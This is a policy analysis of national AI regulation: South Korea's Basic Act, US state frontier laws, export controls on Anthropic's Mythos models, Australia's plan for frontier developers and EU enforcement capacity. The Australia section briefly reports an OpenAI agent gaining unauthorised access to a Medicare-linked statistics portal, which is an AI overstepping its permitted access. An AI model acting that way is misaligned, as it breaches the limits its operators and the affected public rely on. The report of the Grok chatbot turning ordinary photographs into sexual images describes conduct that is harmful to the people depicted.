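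The Enforcement Decree, which contains the government's detailed rules under the Act, sets the frontier test. A system must be trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and carry risks that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore exempt from the duties if its technology is out of date or if nobody can show that it carries such risks. Anyone with the training records can check the computing condition, but the other two require judgement. The test covers AI systems in general, so a very large single-purpose system could in principle qualify, whereas the EU's equivalent covers only general-purpose models. No Korean model had reached the computing threshold when Park wrote.

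Critics of different kinds object to the threshold. Park points out that newer models gain much of their ability from computation during use, which a training threshold ignores. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation, goes further and calls for the Assembly to drop computing power as a trigger. It proposes that the Korea AI Safety Institute test deployed systems and publish the results.

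A foreign operator must appoint a local representative if its yearly turnover reaches 1 trillion won, among other triggers. For a firm of that size, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 percent of turnover.

Even that fine is mostly on hold. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, a scientist turned lawmaker, proposed delaying the Act's enforcement for three years, but her committee didn't support the bill. The ministry instead chose the grace period of at least a year. A December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups, which the Stimson Center cites, found that 98 percent did not feel ready to comply.

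### How the ministry narrowed the Act

The ministry asked its agencies to write the detailed rules, with help from a task force of about eighty experts. It published a draft in September 2025, the final decree on 21 January 2026 and the guidelines a day later, when the Act took effect and firms' duties began.

Those rules shrank the Act partly by defining "high-impact AI" narrowly. The Act lists hiring among the high-impact uses, but the ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring. For energy and drinking water, it covers fully automated supply. The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. The ministry said that few current uses count as high-impact, apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human in most conditions.

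The ministry also narrowed who counts as an operator. The Act recognises developers, who make and supply AI, and "use operators", who provide products or services by using a developer's AI. Before the decree appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum read this as the familiar distinction between developers and deployers, but the ministry stressed the word "provide". A company that uses AI inside its own business doesn't provide it to anyone, so on this reading the company is a user, whom operators have to protect, and not an operator.

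### One hiring tool under two laws

Park illustrates the result with an example. A developer builds software that selects job applicants, a startup resells it unchanged, a company buys it to choose staff, and an applicant sends in a CV.

| Person or firm | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with the full high-risk duties | Developer and use operator, with high-impact duties |
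| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties such as checking the safety mark | Use operator, with high-impact duties |
| Hiring company | Deployer, with duties towards the applicant | User, whom the Act protects |
| Applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, with almost no protection under the Act |

Suppose the software marks down applicants from one region of the country. The EU's law requires the developer to look for that kind of bias before selling the software and to design it so that a person can oversee it. The hiring company has to put someone in charge of that oversight, monitor how the software performs and tell applicants that it uses AI, so an applicant who suspects something is wrong knows where to start.

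Under the ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller owe explanations and protective measures to the hiring company. The hiring company has no duties, even though it decides whom to reject and could overrule the software. Nobody has to tell the applicant that AI was involved. The reseller has to help monitor a tool that runs on someone else's premises, and is supposed to assess how the tool affects the rights of applicants it will never meet. Park calls this an imaginary assessment. If a recruiter at the company reads the scores before deciding, the tool may not count as high-impact at all.

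The Assembly and the ministry are both responsible for this. The Assembly wrote "users" into the articles on notice and protection, where the EU's law covers affected persons. The ministry then classed the hiring company as a user. If the ministry had classed it as a use operator, which Park thinks the wording of the Act supports, the company would at least have had to manage the risk and keep a human in charge. Korean courts might still read the Act that way, since the guidelines do not bind them.

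Park traces the mistake to the ministry's history with telecom law, which protects business customers as well as consumers because a phone company has power over both. A software developer seldom has that power over a large employer, and the two can settle their rights by contract. Park has decent evidence that Korean officials think in telecom terms. The communications regulator, a separate body, issued a guideline in January 2026 that applies telecom law broadly to AI services, although the Supreme Court had cancelled a telecom-law sanction against Facebook in 2023. But Park also gives a simpler explanation for the ministry's reading. The ministry wanted to spare the whole economy a new burden, so it excluded every firm that merely uses AI, and a ministry with no telecom history could have done the same.

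The EU has postponed its high-risk rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027, as 이광욱, a lawyer writing for iNews24, notes, so a rejected applicant in Lyon cannot yet rely on them either. The Korean applicant also has rights outside South Korea's AI Act. Since 2024 the country's privacy law has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions, though this helps little if a recruiter signs off on the machine's choice.

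### Confusion over scope

Ten months after the Act took effect, lawyers still disagreed about whom it covers. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, reported by 김동원 of ZDNet Korea, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans. Because the customer receives only a loan and the AI never leaves the bank, the bank could argue that it provides no AI, is neither a developer nor a use operator, and need not tell applicants how it assessed them. Kang said that the Act leaves room for this argument and wanted the definition fixed. If applicants don't know that AI made a decision about them, they can hardly contest it.

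The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, complains of the opposite problem. In late October it asked for nineteen changes to AI law. According to 박동해 of the *Busan Ilbo*, it objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers. The two complaints can hardly both be right about the present law, and both depend on what it means to "provide" AI.

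The list of high-impact uses causes similar problems. Kang asked whether it includes setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. When an employee consults an AI score before making a decision, someone has to judge how much the score influenced it, and the Act provides no way to measure that. Kang said that firms are considering a separate medium-risk category for services that fall short of high-impact but could harm consumers. At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the Act deals poorly with compensation and with how developers and operators should share responsibility when an AI agent causes harm. Jung still wanted the government to study the costs of any new rule before adopting it.

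### Repairing the Act

The government had acknowledged many of these flaws before the Act had been in force for a month. Its AI Action Plan, finalized in February 2026, says that the regulatory articles lack clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with international practice. The plan's drafters had considered delaying the Act but chose to let it take effect and amend it afterwards, which they described as second best. Item 34, for which Park's group supplied the prototype, tells the ministry to change whom the Act protects from the "user" to the "affected person", to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and to limit a developer's duties once others control its system.

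Since March, a group of fifty people from universities, industry and civic organisations has worked on the reform. A smaller team began drafting the articles in September, 이나연 of ZDNet Korea reported, and the ministry is aiming for reform in the last quarter of 2026. Where opinion is sharply divided, the drafters may offer the Assembly several versions of the same article. This is honest about the disagreement, but it returns the hardest choices to the Assembly, which made the original mistakes.

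Members of the Assembly haven't waited. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. They include proposals to:

- let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety;
- make operators set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do;
- exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty;
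- have developers add machine-readable marks while service providers add visible ones;
- count AI that assigns tasks or manages workers as high-impact.

The amendments that have succeeded so far mostly promote AI. Since 21 July public bodies have had to give AI products priority consideration when they buy, according to the newspaper *Edaily*, and the government supports groups who struggle to use AI. An October amendment also requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data, as 이경태 of Newspim reported. Politicians seem to agree much faster on supporting the industry than on who protects job applicants.

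On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for all future AI legislation, partly because so many AI bills were being introduced. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members and ministries had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. Under the framework, ministries should amend the Basic Act or an existing law before proposing a new one, except on defence and national security, which the Basic Act doesn't cover. Rules for companies should clarify existing duties more than add new ones, but the government promises to legislate quickly if misuse of AI begins to endanger lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

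The committee will also check whether ministries follow the framework, which may matter more than its wording. A month earlier, Lee Hae-min, the presidential secretary for AI, had complained that barriers between ministries slow down good policy (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*).

### Fitted or weakened?

The ministry describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation, and there is a fair case for it. The Act the Assembly passed duplicated duties and left roles unclear. A broad reading would have put every hospital, bank and shop that uses AI under a new regulator, on top of the sector laws they already follow. Support for AI regulation had also weakened abroad. Canada's bill had died, the US federal government was attacking state AI laws, and the EU was delaying its own rules. The ministry could narrow the Act by decree without waiting for the Assembly.

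Civic groups see the same changes as a retreat. When the Act took effect, they said it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The Human Rights Commission had opposed any postponement, and in December 2025 it asked the ministry to strengthen the draft decree. The Stimson Center illustrates the groups' concern with the chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, and for which the Basic Act could have required at most a label. Victims do have recourse under separate criminal law, which punishes people who make such images intending to distribute them.

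Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP in September 2025, called the draft decree largely an empty shell. He noted that the Act allowed the ministry to add high-impact uses to the list, but that the ministry chose not to. He expected privacy law, whose regulator has real powers, to govern AI instead. Some of his criticism is out of date, since he wrote before the final decree.

Industry critics find the same Act too burdensome. ITIF objects to labels that are easy to remove and to assessments that produce paperwork without showing whether a system is safe. It wants each ministry to set measurable targets for AI in its own field. Small firms complain that they must meet the same requirements as companies with legal departments. Both sides may be right, since a rule can burden a reseller with documents that help nobody and still leave the applicant unprotected, which is roughly what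 happens in Park's hiring example.

Park and the civic groups agree on that example, though they otherwise disagree. Park thinks the EU's approach over-regulates and would like sector rules and international standards to replace much of the Korean Act, while the civic groups wanted the EU's approach from the start. Both want the law to protect the people AI affects.

### Needed, or merely what happens?

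The Korean case is good evidence that institutions reshape a borrowed law. A ministry seeking authority, a distracted committee and determined civic groups all shaped the Act before it passed, and the ministry's guidelines then changed who owed duties to whom. Park's account suggests that an international AI standard is unlikely to come through national politics unchanged.

South Korea's experience is weak evidence that the changes were needed. The country never applied the EU's rules unaltered, so nobody knows how they would have worked there. Fines have been on hold since South Korea's AI Act took effect, and there are no figures on the harm the Act has prevented or the costs it has imposed.

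Some of the proposed repairs would also bring the Korean law closer to the EU's. Item 34 would restore the separate roles and the affected persons that the Assembly left out. The bill that makes developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service providers for visible ones would divide duties much as the EU does. The bill on managing workers would add a use that the EU already lists as high-risk. If a country fixes its law by restoring what it had removed, the removal was probably more an error than an adaptation. This also counts against Legrand's strong claim, because Korean lawyers understood the European categories well enough to see what their own law had left out.

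The exemptions for products under sector law seem to fit Korean institutions better, though the EU also leaves cars, ships and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. Even Park's advice to other countries, to define roles clearly and put technical detail into international standards, isn't specific to Korea.

The best institutional argument for tailoring concerns who enforces the law. South Korea's privacy law is a useful comparison, because the European Commission decided in 2021 that it protects personal data about as well as EU law does. Its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has acted against powerful foreign services, and in February 2025 it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. So a law close to Europe's can have force in South Korea when a regulator built for the purpose applies it. The comparison is imperfect, because the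 privacy law is older than the AI law and carries much heavier fines, but it suggests that the choice of regulator deserves more attention than where the text came from. Park also worries about coordination. Leaving AI to sector ministries may suit the United States, where a White House budget office can keep agencies in line, but South Korea has a weaker tradition of coordination, so he wants the presidential committee to provide it.

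South Korea's computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the EU's, and the country's institutions do not easily explain the difference. Park found that the ministry changed little in the frontier rules because they concern so few developers. Californian law uses the same threshold, and the Korean article drew partly on an earlier Californian bill, so the number that looks most like South Korea's own choice may also be borrowed. Whether it suits the country depends on industry, specifically on which firms train models using between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

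## Industry structure: countries that build frontier AI and countries that import it

The third premise in the case for tailoring is that the rules a country can usefully adopt depend on which firms it hosts. A government with a frontier developer on its territory can question the engineers, inspect the training records and stop a release. Other governments have to regulate the people who sell and use the model, or give the foreign developer a reason to cooperate.

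### Training and use

Only a state with authority over the developer can directly enforce rules on how a model is trained. Most countries can more easily enforce rules on how a model is used, but those rules do not change the model itself.

Schwab and colleagues count a country as a host if a developer headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the United States and China qualified in July 2026, according to published estimates. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both firms' models fall below the threshold, so France and Canada are importers under this definition.

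Importing states have four main levers.

| Lever | Whom it binds | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Foreign developers that want to sell in the country | EU duties on models with systemic risk | A developer can stay away if the market is small |
| Procurement | Firms that sell to the government | Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI | Covers only public purchases |
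| Local representative | Large foreign firms | Article 36 of South Korea's AI Basic Act | Gives the ministry someone to send orders to, but no control over training |
| Duties on deployers | Organisations in the country that use the model | The UAE central bank's guidance to the firms it licenses | A deployer usually can't change the model |

How much leverage a country gets from market access depends on the size of its market and its penalties. The EU can fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion up to 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is about $20,000, so it is unlikely to be the reason such a company obeys the Korean ministry.

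The other measures can work better than their legal form suggests. Japan's procurement guideline creates no enforceable duty, but companies seeking government contracts must show that their systems have passed tests, and must do so again after a major update. A UAE bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. In Chile, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on shopping sites now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency recommended it, although industry resisted at first. In each case the authority already had a relationship with the firms. But none of these measures gives a government much say over what a model can do.

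### What California and New York require

The United States is the clearest case of a host country, and its strictest rules on developers come from two states.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information when releasing it, but most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These firms must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and protect their models from theft. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and they may not punish employees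 who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

Catastrophic risk here means a serious chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California sets no minimum level of safety for models. A developer chooses its own thresholds, and breaks the law if it ignores them or makes false statements about the risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

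The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December after lawmakers accepted amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in 2027 and requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and a transparency report on each model, and to report serious incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. In November 2026, 김동원 of ZDNet Korea reported that New York had already started to register the firms the act covers.

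Most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California, so New York is close to being an importer. It still adopted nearly the same duties as California. New York's market is large enough that developers won't leave it, and a firm that has already written a framework for California can publish much the same document in New York.

### One federal rule or many state rules

The dispute between Washington and the states is the argument over tailoring on a smaller scale. Under *pre-emption*, federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state requirements. Both produce some uniformity, but a floor lets a state such as California adopt stricter requirements than Texas, while a ceiling doesn't.

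In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace state ones, so regulation would have been uniform mainly because there was hardly any. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the removal, was worried about the clause's effect on her state's law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. Tennessee wrote that law for its large music industry, which makes it a clear example of the industry premise.

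President Trump tried again in December 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one applies pressure instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states. It also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and the states' own use of AI. The legislative framework that followed in March 2026 called on Congress to act in six areas, which Park lists as children, communities, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and education. Catastrophic risk, which SB 53 addresses, is not among them.

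By December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. The draft Senate bill would override state AI laws in exchange for a stronger federal rule, which would let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic had been circulating a different draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, that draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was too imprecise and would change. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November.

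Supporters of a single federal rule say a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow, especially for small firms. That argument is stronger for hiring tools or chatbots, which thousands of companies sell, than for frontier safety, where the laws cover a handful of very rich developers and the two main states have nearly the same requirements. Opponents reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to act, so if it forbids state laws before passing its own, there may be no binding rule. Opponents can agree that one good federal rule would be better than fifty state ones and still object to giving up existing laws before that rule is in place.

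California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state nonetheless objects to the federal government pre-empting state rules, although California did put its own rule in place before overriding local ones.

California and the federal government host the same companies but have reached different conclusions about them, so the premise that industry determines the right rules doesn't explain their dispute very well. Hosting a developer gives a government more power over it, but also brings jobs, tax revenue and lobbyists that make the government reluctant to use that power.

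### The export control on Mythos 5

The federal government has been much more willing to control who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a Korean engineer in San Francisco, just as it did for a customer in Seoul.

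The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, and much of what outsiders know comes from letters that reporters obtained. The stated fear was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a letter obtained by Reuters and reported in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). The department relied on two legal powers, according to Cyber Security News. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The department had never before used the first power against an AI model already on sale.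 Lawyers questioned whether rules written for the transfer of technology cover someone who merely uses a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

After Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, access returned in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. US companies were the first to benefit, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. A third letter removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to *U.S. Lifts Export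 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

Importing countries lost access suddenly and had no one to appeal to. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A Korean bank using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software, for example, would have lost the tool overnight. The Korean ministry had no part in the talks that restored access, and the bank would have had none either. The host government gained a promise of cooperation on future releases that no importing government has been able to get in the same way.

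Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, concluded that the country must keep its own ability to build frontier models. He warned in August that export controls could return at any time and that "disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities" (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha used to run an AI research centre at Naver, one of the Korean firms that might benefit. He also admitted that the government should review whether its project to develop domestic models was still viable.

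The episode is strong evidence that importers are in a different position from hosts. But no Korean safety rule, however well it suited the country, would have kept Mythos 5 running in Seoul, so the episode mostly supports different supply policies, such as domestic models, contracts with several developers and plans for a sudden cut-off.

### What twenty importers have enacted

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is the best available evidence on how importing jurisdictions use their levers. Five researchers searched laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills in nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included instruments that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that addressed a risk specific to such models. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They recorded an absence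 where a complete search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The final set contains 101 instruments and 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

One reason for caution is that the four subjects and their definitions come largely from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The study also excludes national security and defence. None of the researchers could work in Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew, so they relied on AI translation, checked by back-translation and by experts. They also studied what the texts require, which can differ from what happens. For example, their Japanese interviewee said that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

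The sample is still a useful test of the industry premise, because all twenty jurisdictions have the same relation to the frontier. If hosting decided which rules a country adopts, their rules should look alike. In one respect they do, since outside the EU and South Korea binding duties hardly ever apply to the company that trained the model. They apply instead to banks, online platforms, courts and people who make illegal images, and four in five of the responsible bodies existed before they took on AI.

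The legal form varies much more. South Korea has a general statute with a decree under it. Britain and Australia spread their rules over many lesser documents, Taiwan combines general guidance with binding laws on particular subjects, and France and Germany take their binding rules from the EU. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills, though none has passed, while richer countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues suggest that ambition may fall as industry grows, but don't claim to have shown it. A Canadian expert told them that Canada's preference for sector rules reflects the priority it gives to commercialising AI, which would fit that explanation.

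Industry therefore seems to explain whom an importer regulates better than it explains how.

### Does the Korean Act require developers to test their models?

According to the paper's abstract, only the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but the body of the paper names two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Basic Act.

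Article 30 is weak. Operators that offer high-impact AI are supposed to try to have it verified and certified beforehand, but there is no penalty for those who don't. The article is also more about uses such as hiring and medical devices than about a model's abilities. On this point, the paper's abstract is more accurate than its body.

Article 32, which binds the developers of the largest systems, is the better candidate for an exception, but Schwab and colleagues count its duties as risk assessment, not evaluation. Article 55 of the EU's Act requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming, so a developer that runs no tests has broken the law. Under Article 32, a developer might argue that describing the dangers it foresees and the precautions it has taken counts as an assessment.

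A sensible ministry wouldn't accept a risk assessment done without testing for a frontier model, since it is hard to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack without testing it. South Korea's ministry could also settle the matter in its detailed notice for operators above the computing threshold, on which it was still consulting in July 2026. The finding therefore holds in the narrow sense that the EU is the only one of the twenty whose law expressly requires developers to test. South Korea comes closest of the others.

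### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes on middle powers and AI, thinks importing countries should stop trying to control how frontier models are built. Schwab and colleagues describe his argument and use their mapping to examine it.

Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act, the leading attempt by an importer to regulate developers, has faltered because the EU keeps delaying parts of it and enforcement against American developers is politically fragile. International agreements won't fill the gap, since they can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In the past, countries could regulate foreign technology companies partly because few politicians in the companies' home countries paid attention, but AI is now too prominent for those politicians to ignore.

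He also thinks that importers are losing ground, because AI disrupts their economies while the profits and tax revenue go elsewhere. In his view, using their own laws to restrain frontier development was never very effective and is now counterproductive. He also considers it a mistake for these countries to seek sovereignty over AI, which he thinks would leave them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks the work they can do well is governing how hospitals, companies and public agencies use AI.

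If Leicht is right, an importer would need a different trigger, duty and enforcing body from a host, so the industry premise holds for most of a rule. Schwab and colleagues point out that most importers already do roughly what he recommends, since the great majority of the importers' provisions concern deployment.

His point about the politics is well supported. The AI Office's power to punish developers is so new that nobody yet knows whether the office will use it against a large American company. But his argument depends on deployers being able to prevent the harm. They often can in hiring, where an employer can check the software's scores or stop using it. They can do much less about someone who uses a model to prepare a biological attack, because that person isn't a supervised deployer like a hospital or bank. For the most serious risks, a country that governs only deployment has to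 rely on the rules of the country where the developer is based.

Leicht accepts procurement as the one way for importers to influence suppliers. He separates conditions that require the same evidence from suppliers wherever the model was built from conditions that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as the first step towards protectionism. No instrument in the mapping favours domestic suppliers. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a reason to produce it, and each government would still only be deciding what to buy.

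### Australia's plan

Australia is a hard case for Leicht. It hosts no frontier developer and accounts for less than 2 percent of the world economy. In 2025 its government dropped plans for an EU-style AI Act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* recounts. It changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech that invited frontier AI investors and signalled that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's commentary *From Principles to Power Points*.

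On 10 November Albanese said frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

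These duties fall on the developer and apply during development, which is what Leicht advises importers against. They respond to an incident that deployment rules would probably have missed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, when OpenAI told it, and considered the disclosure inadequate. If the agent came from outside Australia, as the accounts suggest, there was no Australian deployer to regulate, and a rule for Australian hospitals or agencies that use AI would have changed nothing, except perhaps by making the portal harder to break into.

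The plan has not been tested, though. The government has set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The duties would cover developers of the most technologically advanced models, but the government has not set a numerical threshold or decided the exact criteria. It also presents the duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. Developers may want Australian land and electricity for data centres, which gives the government something to bargain with, but its interest in attracting investment also gives it a motive to soften the duties if a large investor objects.

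A developer could withhold its best model from Australia, and the likelihood depends on how much extra work the country demands. Suppose an outside laboratory has already evaluated a model to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice. If Australia accepts the same report, selling there adds little cost, and the developer has little reason to leave. If Australia insists on its own tests in its own format, the cost rises while the revenue stays the same. A small importer therefore has more influence over developers when its duties and test methods resemble those of larger markets. The division between countries that build frontier AI and countries that import it gives importers a reason to tailor less.

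If Australia's bill passes with a binding duty of independent evaluation, the EU would no longer be the only jurisdiction in the mapping with an express duty of this kind. Australia's duty might go further than the EU's, since the EU's Act doesn't strictly require an outside tester.

### A threshold that no Korean model meets

South Korea's computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP remains puzzling because no Korean model had reached it by 30 July 2026. If one had, Schwab and colleagues would have classed the country as a host. There is no sign that one has reached it since, and at the end of August Ha was still discussing how the country could narrow the gap with frontier models.

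A rough formula shows who benefits from the higher number. The computation used to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that the model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the Korean one. A Korean firm that trained this model would have no frontier duties at home.

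The science minister makes the industrial case for tailoring AI governance to national context, arguing that a country still catching up has different interests from the leaders. Exempting domestic developers until they reach the frontier saves them paperwork. But a firm that also sells its model in Europe has to meet the European duties anyway, so the exemption mainly helps firms that sell only at home.

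The high threshold makes more sense as industrial policy than as safety policy. Only foreign developers can meet it, and the ministry has the least power over them. The ministry can inspect a company in Seongnam or Seoul, demand its records and question its staff, but it has exempted those companies. An importing country that tailored its rule to what it can enforce would start with the developers it can reach.

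The threshold is in the Enforcement Decree, so the government can lower it without the National Assembly's approval. The case for lowering it will get stronger if the domestic project succeeds, because Korean ministries, banks and schools would then depend on models whose developers never had to send the ministry a risk assessment.

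## State capacity: one EU law, many national administrations

All 27 EU governments must carry out the AI Act, but in June 2026, ten months after the deadline, two thirds of them had not finished naming the offices that would do so. Because the same text applies in Malta and Germany, the EU is a good place to test the premise that governments differ in their ability to carry out rules. Some supporters of tailoring argue from this premise that a rule should not require more than a state can do. They say that otherwise officials enforce the rule at random or not at all, firms learn to ignore it, and people are less protected than they would have been under a more modest rule.

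### What state capacity consists of

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its own rules. For AI it has four components, and a government can be strong in one and weak in the others.

| Component | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | People able to evaluate a model, per model or firm they supervise; unfilled posts | Whether they know the sector where firms use the AI |
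| Access to models and computing power | Whether testers get the model without its safeguards, and internal records; computing hours available | Whether the developer has shown them its strongest model |
| Legal powers | Powers to demand documents, test, order changes and fine, and how often the authority has used each | Whether politicians would back a large fine |
| Coordination | Number of bodies that must agree; time a case takes to pass between them | Informal contacts that make a clumsy structure work |

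Raw totals of computing power can mislead. Prabhakar and colleagues separate public supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud regions because each gives a different kind of access. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine has 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, but a safety tester also needs to know who may use them and for how long.

The same staff can be more than adequate for one task and wholly inadequate for another. *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, classifies government tasks by whether they take many separate transactions, whether front-line officials have to use their own judgement, whether they impose an obligation or deliver a service, and whether anyone already knows how to do them.

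Thousands of employers may use hiring software, and an inspector has to judge each case. Supervising frontier models involves a few dozen firms at most, but there is no settled method for showing that a model is safe. A government therefore needs many ordinary inspectors for hiring software and a few very good specialists for frontier models. A small country may be able to train the inspectors but still fail to hire the specialists, because AI companies can pay them far more.

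### Copying the form of an institution

In the same book, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock explain why some governments keep passing good laws that change little. They call the pattern *isomorphic mimicry*, a term with roots in biology. Some harmless snakes have the coloured bands of a venomous species, so predators avoid them. Similarly, a government can set up an anti-corruption agency with the same statute, logo and organisation chart as a successful one abroad, and the agency may still catch nobody.

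The argument is that donors, investors and foreign governments reward new laws and agencies because these are much easier to see than whether inspectors do their jobs. Ministers gain legitimacy from copied laws and agencies, so they have less reason to attempt the slower and more painful work of changing how officials behave. The copies also hide the failure from people who might have complained. This literature often cites Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100 on one international index in the late 2000s, while its practice scored far lower.

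The authors also warn of *premature load bearing*. A weak organisation that takes on too many duties too early may collapse under them, as a broken leg does if the patient walks on it too soon. Officials then find ways to cope, such as approving every file unread, and those habits outlast the overload. The authors recommend starting from a problem that local people recognise, trying small changes, keeping what works and letting the institution grow out of that.

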